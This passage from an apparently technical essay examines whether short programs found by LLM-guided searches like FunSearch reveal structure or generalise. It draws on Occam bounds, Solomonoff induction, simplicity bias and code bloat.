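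The three programs have nearly the same length and do the same amount of work, so neither K nor Kt would lead us to expect such different results. The regularity in rule 30 is also real, although it is very hard to see from the output. Silva reports a 74.5-bit program that prints the first 500 values of the rule's central column.

Secure pseudorandom generators, which are standardly assumed to exist, are an extreme case of this. They expand a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. A million-bit output might come from a 256-bit seed and a short, fast program, so its Kt is low. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time observer without the seed, the outputs have nearly maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

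Limited time can also favor a longer program. In another experiment with rule 54, models with too little computing to work through every step did better by learning the larger patterns that form in the rows and how these move and collide. This takes a longer description than the rule itself. Above a certain amount of computing, models that wrote out the intermediate rows did better and the epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because these models had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly.

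Epiplexity is hard to apply to a single cap set. It is defined for a distribution of data, and researchers estimate it by training neural networks because they can't search all programs. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) analyzes a newer, differentiable approximation. The experiments with automata are still relevant to the argument about program search, because they show that a program's length and speed are poor guides to what we can learn from its output.

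### Short, quick and without a visible pattern

The counting argument still holds under a time limit, so an object much longer than the program that produces it is rare, and in that sense regular, though a person may not be able to see the regularity.

The cap set skeleton can produce an example if the priority function returns a pseudorandom number calculated from the point's coordinates. Such a function takes about 40 characters of Python, or 320 bits at 8 bits per character. The skeleton still builds a valid cap set, stopping only when every remaining point would complete a line with two chosen ones. Each pair of chosen points rules out just one other point, so the set must have at least 115 points, and a stored copy takes at least 830 bits. The function is much shorter and runs in a fraction of a second, so the set is a structured object by the definition used so far. But it would look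 arbitrary to anyone who saw only the points, and they would learn nothing about cap sets from the formula behind it.

Such a set probably wouldn't score well, because good objects are rare. A program with time to test a billion random candidates can be expected to find objects that occur about once in a billion. If good objects are much rarer than that, a short, quick program that produces one must be exploiting some structure.

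A short program that runs for a long time may exploit a regularity in the problem and still produce an object with no regularity that we can see. Suppose a short routine starts from a pseudorandom arrangement, makes a small change, keeps it if the score improves, and repeats this millions of times. The evaluator determines which changes to keep, so these decisions add nothing to the routine's length. The routine works if small improvements tend to lead to larger ones, which depends on how scores vary across arrangements. The final arrangement can be excellent and still look disordered. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, the evolved programs are also search routines, each with a time budget of, say, 100 seconds.

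It therefore helps to check whether a program is searching. If a different random seed or a shorter run gives a different or worse object, it probably is, and its length is then weak evidence of a visible pattern. FunSearch's program for the 512-point cap set shows little sign of searching, since it uses no random numbers and goes through the points once without undoing a choice.

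## Why a short program should work on unseen cases

The Occam bound, a theorem from learning theory, gives a reason to expect that a short program that works on the known cases will also work on unseen ones, provided that the known cases are a random sample of the cases we care about. Some program searches have such a sample, but a search for cap sets does not.

### The Occam bound

In *Occam's razor* (1987), Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved that any efficient method of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the observations is also an efficient way to learn. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this theorem for programs that takes only a few steps to derive.

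Suppose an unknown rule labels every input "yes" or "no". We draw m inputs independently from the same distribution, are given their correct labels, and want a program that imitates the rule. A program's error is the probability that it mislabels a new input from that distribution.

Any one program with an error above ε labels all m examples correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). For example, a program that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of labeling all of 200 random examples correctly.

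But a search chooses its program after seeing the examples, and with enough candidates a bad one may pass by luck. The union bound deals with this. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. An alphabet of S symbols allows S^L programs of length L, so the probability that any of them has an error above ε and still fits all the examples is at most

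S^L × e^(−εm).

We want the total over all lengths to stay below some small number d. We can allot d/(2L²) of it to the programs of length L, because these shares add up to less than d. Setting the expression above equal to d/(2L²) and solving for ε gives the Occam bound:

error ≤ [L ln S + ln(2L²/d)] / m.

With probability at least 1 − d, this holds for every program that fits all the examples, where L is that program's length. It doesn't matter how the search found the program. If the search tries programs from the shortest up, it returns one no longer than the shortest correct program, so L can also be the length of the shortest correct program.

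For a program of 50 symbols from an alphabet of 64, with d = 0.01, L ln S is about 208 and the other term is about 13, so the numerator is about 221. With 200 examples the bound is 1.1, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. With 2,000 examples it is 0.11, and with 100,000 it is 0.002. With only ten examples, the bound exceeds 1 for any program longer than one symbol, so it guarantees nothing.

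The bound gives no support to a memorized solution, however large the sample, because a table of the examples grows as fast as the sample. In *Occam's Razor*, a chapter in Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani's textbook on learning theory, such a table takes n + 1 bits per example when each input has n bits. Every bit of program length adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the bound's numerator, so the table's bound is at least 0.69 × (n + 1), which is above 1 even for one-bit inputs.

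It is roughly enough for the program's length to grow more slowly than the number of examples, even if the program isn't the shortest possible. *Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2021) uses this weaker condition to design PolyGen, a system that writes programs with nested if-then-else statements from input-output examples. The paper compares PolyGen with Eusolver, which tries small pieces of code first but doesn't limit how many it combines. In one of the paper's examples, the correct program returns x + 1, y + 1 or z + 1, depending on the inputs. Eusolver may instead collect the constants from −1 to 5, one for each output in the examples, which amounts to building a table.

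To find the correct program for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list, Eusolver needed 393 examples and PolyGen needed 10. The two systems differ in more than the length of their programs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. But a third system, Esolver, which always returns the smallest program that fits the examples, generalized almost as well as PolyGen on the problems it could solve, though it solved far fewer.

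### Fresh examples can replace shortness

The length term in the bound accounts for our choosing the program after seeing the examples. If we fix the program first and then test it on fresh random examples, there is only one candidate, so the bound needs no length term. A program of any length that passes 200 fresh examples has an error of at most ln(1/0.01)/200, or about 0.023, with 99% confidence.

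Singhal and colleagues hold back some of the examples, let a language model propose programs from the rest, and choose the program that does best on the held-back ones. Because the model gets no feedback from the held-back examples, even a million candidates add only ln(1,000,000/0.01), or about 18, to the numerator, compared with 221 for all the programs of up to 50 symbols. The researchers often recovered the exact rule from 200 labelled examples in total, too few for the Occam bound to guarantee anything about a program of that length.

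FunSearch, by contrast, builds new candidates from the ones that scored best, so its programs depend on the cases used to score them. If those cases are a random sample, a program's shortness can still provide a guarantee about its performance on unseen cases. But when fresh cases are easy to get, testing the final program on them gives a stronger guarantee than measuring its length.

### Solomonoff's predictions

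In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict a sequence without needing a random sample. If a universal computer reads coin tosses as its program, the probability that it runs a particular program of k bits is 2^−k. The probability that its output begins with a given sequence is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that produce the sequence, with short programs contributing the most. Solomonoff's method predicts the next bit by comparing the total probability of the programs that continue the sequence with 0 to the total for those that continue it with 1.

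A forecast's loss is log2(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the bit that came next. If a 300-bit program generates the sequence, Solomonoff's forecasts lose at most 300 bits in total, however long the sequence continues, because that program alone contributes 2^−300 to the probability of every opening stretch. A forecast that gives the correct bit less than an even chance loses more than one bit, so this can happen fewer than 300 times.

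The same kind of guarantee holds when no program generates the sequence exactly. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the general result for a weighted average of predictors. On every sequence, the average loses at most log2(1/w) bits more than any predictor included in it, where w is that predictor's initial weight.

These guarantees are weak for short sequences. Someone who always gives 0 and 1 equal chances loses one bit per term, so a limit of 300 bits is no improvement on this until the sequence has more than 300 terms. As with storage, the guarantee helps only when the program is shorter than the data. The limit also applies only to the total loss, not to when it occurs. If a sequence follows one rule for a million terms and then switches to another, the forecasts may fail badly at the switch without exceeding the limit.

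The guarantee holds for the weighted average, not for the shortest program. A search that always predicts with the shortest program that still fits eliminates that program when it makes a wrong prediction. But nearly 2^300 programs may be shorter than the correct one, so the search could in principle make about that many mistakes, while the weighted average would make fewer than 300.

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's average exactly, and any predictor that a computer can calculate loses the guarantee. Sterkenburg presents a simple version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. Given any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A program consisting of the predictor and a few extra lines generates this sequence, yet the predictor never learns it.

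### How MDL fits in

MDL looks for the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H). If H gives the data a probability P, an efficient code takes about log2(1/P) bits to write them down, so L(D|H) is about log2(1/P). In Solomonoff's average, the contribution of H is its weight multiplied by this probability:

2^−L(H) × P = 2^−(L(H) + L(D|H)).

MDL therefore uses only the hypothesis that contributes most to the average. When a program must fit every example exactly, L(D|H) is zero, so MDL selects the shortest program that fits, which also has the best Occam bound.

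If the program may get some examples wrong, the guarantee changes to

error ≤ share of examples wrong + √([k ln 2 + ln(2/d)] / 2m),

where k is the program's length in bits, in a code where no program is the beginning of another. The 50-symbol program has 300 bits. With 2,000 examples, the square root is about 0.23, and with 100,000 it is about 0.03. Both are much worse than the figures for a perfect fit.

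Minimising the right-hand side means accepting a few mistakes in exchange for a shorter program, as in MDL. The two criteria differ because the right-hand side adds an error rate to a square root, while MDL adds up bits. MDL as statisticians practise it is even further from Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, notes that this form of MDL measures the complexity of whole classes of hypotheses, and that Rissanen called the role of algorithmic complexity in his own work "inspirational, only".

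### Short names and simple rules

It is tempting to read the Occam bound as a proof that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. But the derivation used length only to make sure that there were not too many programs. We could instead give each program any weight w we like, as long as we choose the weights before seeing the examples and they add up to no more than 1. Allotting each program a share w × d of the permitted failure probability leads to

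error ≤ [ln(1/w) + ln(1/d)] / m.

The Occam bound is the special case where w = S^(−L)/(2L²). Someone who preferred long programs could give some of them large weights and get equally good guarantees for those programs.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives an extreme example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). Number all possible rules in some order, and consider only those whose number is p^(p^p) for a prime p no larger than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, there are 168 such rules. If one of them fits every example, then with 99% confidence its error is at most ln(168/0.01)/1,000, or just under 0.01. Yet most of these rules are very long. Even for p = 7, the rule's number has almost 696,000 digits.

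These rules are simple in the sense that each has a short description, such as "the rule for p = 7 in Shalizi's list". This supports Shalizi's point, because a rule can have a short description merely because it is on a short list. He adds that a random selection of rules would work just as well. Most of those rules would have no short description in any ordinary language, but the guarantee would be the same.

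*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) reports that Pedro Domingos made a similar criticism in 1999. The set of hypotheses has to be small, but its members can be simple or complex. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann turned this criticism into a theorem in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). He described an "Anti-Occam" method that considers only the most complex hypotheses, as many as an Occam method would consider, and proved a matching guarantee for it. The Occam and Anti-Occam guarantees can both hold because each assumes that its restricted set contains an approximately correct hypothesis. Herrmann says the guarantees depend mostly on this unstated assumption.

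Sterkenburg (2023) concludes in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that the theory supports a kind of simplicity that belongs to classes of hypotheses rather than to single hypotheses. A class is simple if it can fit few patterns, so a good fit from such a class is unlikely to be luck. In a 2025 sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg quotes Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, who accept in their standard textbook that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". But it does matter that we choose the description language before seeing the sample.

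This condition is easy to violate in program search. If a researcher adds a helper function that stores the examples' answers, a one-symbol program can call it and fit the examples perfectly, but its length no longer justifies any confidence. Designing a skeleton around the cases that will be used to score programs creates the same problem less obviously. A language model's proposal distribution can also supply the weights, provided that neither its training nor its prompt included the sample. A long but conventional program may then have a better guarantee than a short, strange one.

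Sterkenburg objects similarly to using Solomonoff's theory to defend Occam's razor. Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the weighted averages over all sources that a computer can approximate in a certain sense, with weights that a computer can also approximate. They succeed on sequences from those sources because they give every such source some weight. Weighting the sources this way assumes that the data come from one of them, which the proof of success also assumes. In his later chapter, Sterkenburg points out that feeding the universal machine something other than fair coin tosses can produce the same class of predictors. A program of k bits then no longer has weight 2^−k, so it is unclear what the preference for short programs contributes.

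### Replies to the objection

Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree that the theorem doesn't make simple hypotheses more likely to be true, but they defend starting with short programs as a practical strategy. A small set of hypotheses is useful only if it contains a good one, and we usually don't know where to look. If we start with the shortest programs and gradually allow longer ones, we will eventually include the correct program, if one exists. We can't start with the longest and work down, because programs have no maximum length. Shalizi thinks this argument is unfair to Herrmann's method, which he considers well-defined once we fix a way of representing the hypotheses. He points out that the Occam method also depends on that choice.

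Sterkenburg's sequel defends a preference for simplicity on the grounds that we lose little if it turns out to be wrong. If we treat all programs of up to 1,000 symbols equally, the numerator of the bound is about 4,164 for each of them. With the Occam bound, it is 221 for a program of 50 symbols and only about 4,178 for one of 1,000. We therefore gain a factor of 19 if a 50-symbol program fits, and lose less than half a percent if we need the longest. We can also see which case we are in by looking at the program we find. This is a good reason to favour some programs over others in advance, without assuming that the world is simple, but it doesn't determine which programs to favour.

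Defenders of description length often answer that the choice of language changes lengths by at most a constant, which is a good answer when the sample is large. Suppose translating from one language to another requires an interpreter of 10,000 bits, which adds about 6,930 to the numerator of the bound. With ten million examples, the bound rises by 0.0007. With 100,000 it rises by 0.07, and with 2,000 it rises by about 3.5, which makes the bound useless. A constant of that size can also reverse the length ranking of any two programs that fit a handful of examples.

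Sterkenburg notes that the difference between the two languages "can be literally anything" if we choose them after fixing the data. In practice nobody uses a language designed to make the wrong answer short, and Python existed long before most of the samples people apply it to. But Python is concise for tasks programmers often do, so trusting length in Python means assuming that the new problem resembles those tasks. That assumption may well be reasonable, but it comes from knowledge about problems and does not follow from the mathematics.

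The most substantial reply is that real problems are compressible. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method beats guessing on average over all possible rules. For example, there are 256 ways to assign 0 or 1 to the eight three-bit inputs. Once we know seven of the answers, two assignments remain, and they disagree about the eighth. Over all 256 assignments, any method of predicting it is right exactly half the time. But by the counting argument, almost all rules on a large number of inputs have no short description, so an average over all rules is mostly an average over rules without a pattern, which are not the problems people usually try to solve.

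Keinath-Esmail and Louis point to neural networks as evidence. These are biased towards functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, and they do badly on the great majority of Boolean functions (rules that map a string of bits to a single bit), which are complex. But they work very well on much of the data that people care about, so those data must have structure that suits the bias. They think the main remaining question is why the data have this structure. Part of the answer may be that people tend to ignore problems where simplicity doesn't help, a suggestion that Sterkenburg cites from a textbook.

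Finding a short program that fits a large sample is evidence that the problem is compressible, so we don't always have to assume it. If 2,000 labels came from coin tosses, the chance that any program of up to 300 bits would fit them all is less than 2^301/2^2000, or one in 2^1,699, so luck is not a plausible explanation for such a fit. But with 20 labels, many programs of 300 bits will fit, and knowing that the problem has a short solution doesn't tell us which of them is correct. For example, the doubling rule and the rule for cutting up a disc both have short programs, and they agree on the first five terms.

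### Construction problems have no sample

When FunSearch looks for a cap set in eight dimensions, it scores each program by an exact count of points. No examples are drawn from a distribution, so there is no error on new examples to estimate, and the Occam bound doesn't apply. The bound isn't needed either, because the 512 points produced by a short priority function are a valid cap set whatever the program would do on other inputs.

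The bound doesn't tell us whether a function found in one dimension will work in others. If we counted each dimension as an example, a search in eight dimensions would have a sample of one, and the bound for a 50-symbol program would be 221, which is far too large to be informative. Scoring the program in every dimension from three to eight would raise the sample to six, but the larger problem is that these dimensions are not a random sample of the ones we care about. Even thousands of random draws from this range would show only how the program does between three and eight, not how it does in nine.

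A very short program can be optimal on every tested case and still fail on unseen ones. FunSearch's starting function, "return 0.0", builds the largest possible cap set in one and two dimensions, so a search that scored only those dimensions could not find a higher-scoring program. But the function falls short of the maximum in three dimensions, the first size outside that test.

We can also easily construct the opposite problem by taking a function that works well in every dimension and adding a line that returns 0.0 whenever n is greater than eight. The new function gets the same scores in dimensions one to eight and is only about twenty characters longer. A preference for short code would remove the extra line, which is an advantage if the original rule continues to work above eight dimensions. But if the best constructions there are of a different kind, the correct program needs an exception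 of its own, and the same preference will remove that too.

Extrapolating from small dimensions to large ones requires the extra premise that one rule governs all sizes. Solomonoff's theory doesn't remove this need. Even if we treat the results in successive dimensions as a sequence, the theory's guarantee still allows forecasts to fail at any dimension where the pattern changes, and a handful of dimensions is far too few for the guarantee to help.

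Mathematicians can sometimes prove what the premise asserts. The admissible set in 24 dimensions is a single finite object, but a theorem turns it into large cap sets in arbitrarily high dimensions. The bound of 2.2202 depends on that theorem and on checking the set, so it would still hold if the program had just listed all 237,984 vectors. Without a proof, the best evidence comes from running the program at sizes the search did not score. Success there supports the premise for those sizes and, less strongly, for sizes further away.

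Bin packing is closer to what the theorem requires, because a computer can generate as many random lists of items as we like. If the search scores rules on some of these lists, a version of the bound for numerical scores covers new lists from the same generator, but not longer lists or items with a different spread of sizes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran their evolved rules on larger instances than the search had used, and the rules did well. This is evidence that the rules extrapolate, which the Occam bound could not have guaranteed.

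## What pushes a search toward short code, and what pushes it away

When FunSearch looks for cap sets, its evaluator counts points and does not measure the length of the code. Any tendency toward simple objects or short programs must therefore come from another part of the search. Simple objects have an advantage because more programs build them. But most of those programs are long, so the code tends to grow unless the language model or the design of the search prevents it.

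### Why random programs build simple objects

A monkey typing at random on a keyboard with M keys has a probability of 1/M^1000 of typing the 1,000 digits 010101…. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types, the monkey can produce the same digits by typing the 21 characters `print "01" 500 times;`, which has a probability of 1/M^21. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain why living things contain so many symmetric structures.

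Leonid Levin's coding theorem makes the idea exact. Suppose a universal computer reads coin tosses as its program, as in Solomonoff's theory, and let P(x) be the probability that it prints x. Then

2^−K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c),

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on x. (K(x) is measured here in a code where no program is the beginning of another.) The lower bound holds because the shortest program for x comes up with probability 2^−K(x) on its own. The upper bound is harder to prove. It means that all the longer programs for x together add no more than a constant factor. An object whose complexity is 20 bits lower than another's is therefore about a million times as likely, apart from that constant.

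No program search runs random bits as programs on a universal computer. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derived a weaker version of the theorem for any fixed procedure that turns inputs into outputs and always finishes. In FunSearch, the inputs would be priority functions and the procedure would be the skeleton with its time limit.

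Given the procedure, we can run every input, list the outputs with their frequencies, and assign the shortest codewords to the most frequent ones. A standard code of this kind uses about 1 + log2(1/P(x)) bits for x, so an output that one input in a thousand produces gets a codeword of 11 bits. A frequent output therefore always has a short description given the procedure, and an output without one must be rare. If the procedure is itself simple, frequent outputs are simple even for someone who doesn't know the procedure. This leads to the approximate bound

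P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where K̃(x) is an estimate of complexity based on data compression, and a and b are constants that depend on the procedure.

The bound requires a simple, nonlinear procedure with many possible outputs and many more inputs than outputs. The procedure also must not produce many pseudorandom outputs, because these have short descriptions that a compression program can't find.

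Dingle and colleagues tested the bound on RNA folding, a model of the body's daily rhythm, a financial trading model and a set of rules for drawing plants. In all four, the probability of an output fell steeply as its estimated complexity rose. For RNA molecules of 55 letters, fewer than 0.1% of the possible structures account for half of all sequences, and ten extra bits of complexity lower the bound by a factor of about nine. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists finite state machines, deep neural networks and dynamical systems among other systems where researchers have observed this bias.

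One of their test systems was designed to show no bias towards simple outputs. It multiplies a string of 32 bits by a table of 1,024 random entries, each 1 or −1, and turns each result into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. Some outputs are far more common than others, but the common ones are no simpler than the rest. The table contains much more information than any output, so it determines which outputs are common. When the researchers built the table by repeatedly shifting a single row, the bias appeared only if that row had a very simple pattern.

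A skeleton can have the same effect. The general bound depends on an object's complexity given the skeleton, so a very detailed skeleton can make complicated objects common. FunSearch's cap set skeleton is short and general, which makes it closer to the simple procedures than to the random table.

### Symmetry without selection for symmetry

A search also selects among its outputs, which might cancel the bias. Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of polyominoes, shapes made of square tiles that stick together. Each genome describes up to 16 types of tile and which of their sides attach. They rewarded shapes of exactly 16 tiles and treated all 13,079,255 such shapes as equally fit.

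Only 17 of these shapes, or about one in a million, have the rotational symmetry of a square, yet they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the population. This is because many more genomes build each symmetric shape. A symmetric shape repeats the same few tiles, so it leaves much of the genome free to vary, and every free bit doubles the number of genomes that build the shape. The frequency of each shape in the evolutionary runs closely matched its frequency among random genomes. Shapes that many genomes build turn up early and often, so they usually spread before a rarer shape has appeared.

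Similar patterns appear in nature. RNA molecules of 30 letters can fold into about three million structures, and a database of natural RNA contains 17,603 of them, mostly simple ones. How often each structure occurs among random sequences predicted its frequency in the database fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71.

The same effect may help explain why FunSearch's full-size admissible sets in twelve dimensions were all symmetric. The polyomino simulations had no language model and no reward for short genomes, so this kind of effect can occur without either. To show that it explains FunSearch's result, someone would have to count how often random priority functions build symmetric sets.

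The bias can also work against a search. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* studies biomorphs, branching figures that Richard Dawkins invented to illustrate evolution, and reports that the bias can outweigh differences in fitness. If the best object is complicated, a search may settle on a simple, mediocre one that turns up much more often.

### Simple objects that are hard to reach

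Levin's theorem guarantees that every simple object is common, but the bound of Dingle and colleagues only limits an output's probability from above, so an output can be both simple and rare. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats an abundance of such outputs as a signature of simplicity bias. A procedure that isn't a universal computer may have few inputs that lead to a given simple output. For example, a skeleton that considers points in a fixed order might make it awkward to express a construction that would take two lines of ordinary Python.

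*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* adds that the further an output's probability falls below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. Most inputs are complex, so few of them produce these outputs. If the best cap set is one of these outputs, the number of programs doesn't help the search find it, but a deliberate preference for simple code might.

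A random program may be far more likely to produce a given simple object than a given complex one, but there are so many complex objects that it may still usually produce one of them.

### Why code grows

Python ignores everything after a # on a line, so adding a comment to a program never changes what it does. An alphabet of 64 symbols allows 64^10, or about 10^18, different ten-symbol comments. A program can also contain branches that never run, terms that cancel out and unused variables. For any given behaviour, long programs therefore vastly outnumber short ones.

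Once a search has found a good program, most of the new candidates worth keeping score the same as programs it already has. They are different ways of writing the same behaviour, and most of those ways are long. Langdon and Poli, two researchers in genetic programming, concluded that this causes bloat, the growth of code without a matching gain in score. They compared runs with and without selection on score and found that selection made the programs grow.

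The growth can be enormous. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) evolved programs for the six-bit multiplexer, a standard test problem in which two of the input bits determine which of the other four to return. There are only 64 possible inputs, so a table of all the answers takes 64 bits. After up to 100,000 generations, some of the programs had more than a hundred million nodes, the operations and inputs that make up their code. At times, every program in the population behaved identically for tens or even hundreds of generations. Langdon saw signs that bloat eventually reaches a limit, but only at a size far too large for a person to read.

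Bloat and the bias towards simple outputs both follow from counting programs. Suppose programs can have up to 100 symbols from an alphabet of 64. Object A needs 20 symbols of working code, object B needs 40, and the rest can be padding. A program for A has room for 20 more symbols of padding, so there are 64^20, or about 10^36, times as many programs for A as for B. A program drawn at random is therefore much more likely to build A. But about 98% of the programs for A use all 100 symbols, so a random program that builds A is almost always five times as long as it needs to be.

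If coin tosses choose a program's bits, every extra bit of padding doubles the number of programs but halves the probability of each, so padding doesn't raise their total probability. A search that selects only on score doesn't apply this penalty for length.

A highly structured object can come from a program that is long, hard to follow or padded with unused lines. FunSearch's original function for the 24-dimensional admissible set, for example, contained unused lines. A longer program is also weaker evidence that the object is structured, because it may be long enough to store a copy of the object.

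### What counts as short for a language model

FunSearch's candidates come from a language model, which writes a program one token (a word or a fragment of code) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, p for the one it writes, and the probability P of the whole program is the product of these. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log2(1/P) = the sum of log2(1/p) over all tokens.

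The sum is roughly the number of bits an efficient code would need, so it is a description length, as in MDL. The technique is older than language models. MIT's *Introduction to Program Synthesis* recommends it for searches that assign probabilities to the rules of a grammar, because some search methods handle sums more easily than products.

This kind of length measures how familiar the code is. Suppose a standard sorting routine has 200 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.95. The routine is then about 15 bits long, and the model writes it about once in 28,000 attempts. An unusual formula of ten tokens, each with a probability of 1/64, is 60 bits long, four times as long as the routine, and the model writes it about once in 10^18 attempts.

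A program's description length also depends on the prompt. FunSearch shows the model two earlier functions, and copying a line that is already in the prompt takes very few bits. A small change to a long function can take fewer bits than a new function of three lines, so padding may survive simply because the model copies it.

Dingle and colleagues' argument also applies to a language model, but it shows only that common outputs are simple given the model, and the model itself is far from simple. StarCoder, the open model that Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared with Codey, has 15 billion parameters. Even at one bit per parameter, that is more than 3,000 times the size of the stored copy of FunSearch's largest admissible set. A model that had memorized a published table of vectors could easily reproduce it, whether or not the table had a pattern.

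Familiarity with typical code can still help a search greatly. Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced their language model, Codey, with random edits that inserted, deleted and altered simple operations, while keeping the skeleton and the evolutionary process. The task was to find a symmetric admissible set of 3,003 vectors in 15 dimensions. Two of five runs with Codey found it, while every run with random edits fell at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs. The random edits did better than the researchers had expected, but the gap suggests that knowing what code usually looks like helped much more than any bias of random programs towards simple objects.

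Which code is familiar also depends on the model. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) measured 26 features of evolved programs, such as size and nesting depth, and found that each model tested had its own recognizable style. The shorter of two programs under one model can therefore be the longer under another, just as it can when the programming language changes.

The probability of one exact program also understates how easily a search can reach its behaviour, because many other programs behave similarly. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took 36 cases where a search had found a new best program and reran each prompt ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about three quarters of the original score.

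### Length preferences in FunSearch

FunSearch does have an explicit preference for short code. It groups programs that have identical scores on every test input. To build a prompt, it first chooses groups according to their scores and then draws a program from each. Within a group, the released code gives a program of ℓ characters a weight of

e^(−(ℓ − shortest)/longest),

where "shortest" and "longest" are the lengths of the shortest and longest programs in the group. (The formula printed in the supplement has a sign error and would favour longer programs.)

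This preference is weak. The exponent never falls below −1, so the shortest program is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to be drawn as the longest. If a group contains one program of 300 characters and one of 600, FunSearch draws the shorter one 62% of the time. If coin tosses chose the program, 300 extra characters at 2 bits each would make the longer one 2^600 times less likely. A larger number of long programs can also easily outweigh the preference. If the group contains ten programs of 600 characters and one of 300, FunSearch draws the short one 14% of the time.

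Score matters far more than length in FunSearch. With the default settings in the supplement, a group whose cap set has one more point is at least 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. One more point therefore outweighs almost any amount of extra code. Length also has no effect when an island restarts, because the system copies the first program that reached the surviving island's best score, even if a shorter program later matched it.

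FunSearch also rejects programs that call earlier functions from the prompt, so each function has to contain its own logic. Without this rule, a new function could call an earlier one by name and add a small correction. It would look very short because its measured length would leave out the code it called.

The skeleton probably does more than this preference to keep the evolved function short. The amount of code a model can reliably write also limits the function's length. In his 2024 talk, Romera-Paredes described the model's task as generating concise code, for example fewer than 100 lines. At 40 characters per line, that is 4,000 characters, which is ample room to store the 512-point cap set but far too little for the 237,984-vector admissible set.

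An evaluator can discourage memorization without scoring program length. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, used AlphaEvolve on problems where the labels are arbitrary, such as reconstructing a network from copies that each lack one point. His evaluators typically relabel each test case at random several times and use the worst result, or something close to it, as the score. A program that stores the answer for one labelling fails on the others. A network of ten points has up to 3.6 million labellings, so storing an answer for each is hardly practical, but a rule that ignores labels works for all of them.

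### How code length changes during a run

Code can grow without becoming bloated. As FunSearch's cap set function grew from ten characters to about 630, the cap set it produced in eight dimensions doubled in size. Detecting bloat requires comparing growth in code with growth in score.

Van Stein and colleagues tracked code size in two systems that use language models to evolve algorithms, LLaMEA and Evolution of Heuristics. In LLaMEA, the number of tokens rose consistently over the runs, especially with GPT-4o. More complex code tended to score better in general-purpose optimization and bin packing, but worse in the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The positive correlations are hard to interpret because scores and code size both tend to rise during a run, so they would be correlated even if the extra code contributed nothing. The growth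 in the travelling salesperson runs looks more like bloat, since the code kept getting more complex and, with Evolution of Heuristics, no feature of the code was strongly related to the score.

A longer search can also end with shorter code. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), which evolved programs for controlling machines, increasing the number of model calls from 45 to 200 raised the success rate from 40% to 70% and cut the code from 80 lines to 59. The paper suggests that the later steps removed redundant logic. This comparison of two search budgets shows that code doesn't always grow in a longer search, but it is weak evidence of how often code shrinks.

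Pelleriti and colleagues made the broadest measurements, covering 121 runs with four systems and five language models. In the 59 runs on mathematical problems, the best program typically had 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program. In the 62 runs on programming contest problems, which started from much longer programs, the length hardly changed. This growth is very mild compared with Langdon's hundred million nodes, although each run had only 100 steps.

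However, stable length didn't guarantee that gains on the visible tests would carry over to hidden ones. When the researchers rescored a sample of the contest runs on hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems.

About 30% of the lines the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five steps before. This happened with all five models, as one would expect if a model keeps suggesting the code most familiar from its training.

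In the mathematical runs, the count of hard-coded numbers grew faster than the code itself, reaching 1.70 times its starting value. Adjusting these numbers was the most common edit across all the runs. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their numbers, using an ordinary optimization method with 24 evaluations each. This improved 22 of the programs, and 13 of the 15 they compared with the best score from the whole run matched or beat it. A four-digit number holds about 13 bits that a search can fit to one particular object, so a program can store more and more information about its target while barely getting longer.

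## What it costs to find a short program

A good object can have a short program that no search will find in a reasonable time. Testing one candidate is usually quick, so search time depends mainly on how many candidates must be tried. In an unguided search, that number doubles with each extra bit of program length. Graded scores, built-in structure and a language model's training can greatly reduce it, but only for some programs.

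### Trying every program

The most direct method is to test every string of one character, then every string of two, and so on. Singhal and colleagues point out that the 128 ASCII characters can form 128^10 strings of ten characters, or about 1.2 × 10^21. Ten characters is the length of "return 0.0", the function FunSearch starts from. A computer that tested a billion strings every second would take more than 37,000 years to test all the strings of that length.

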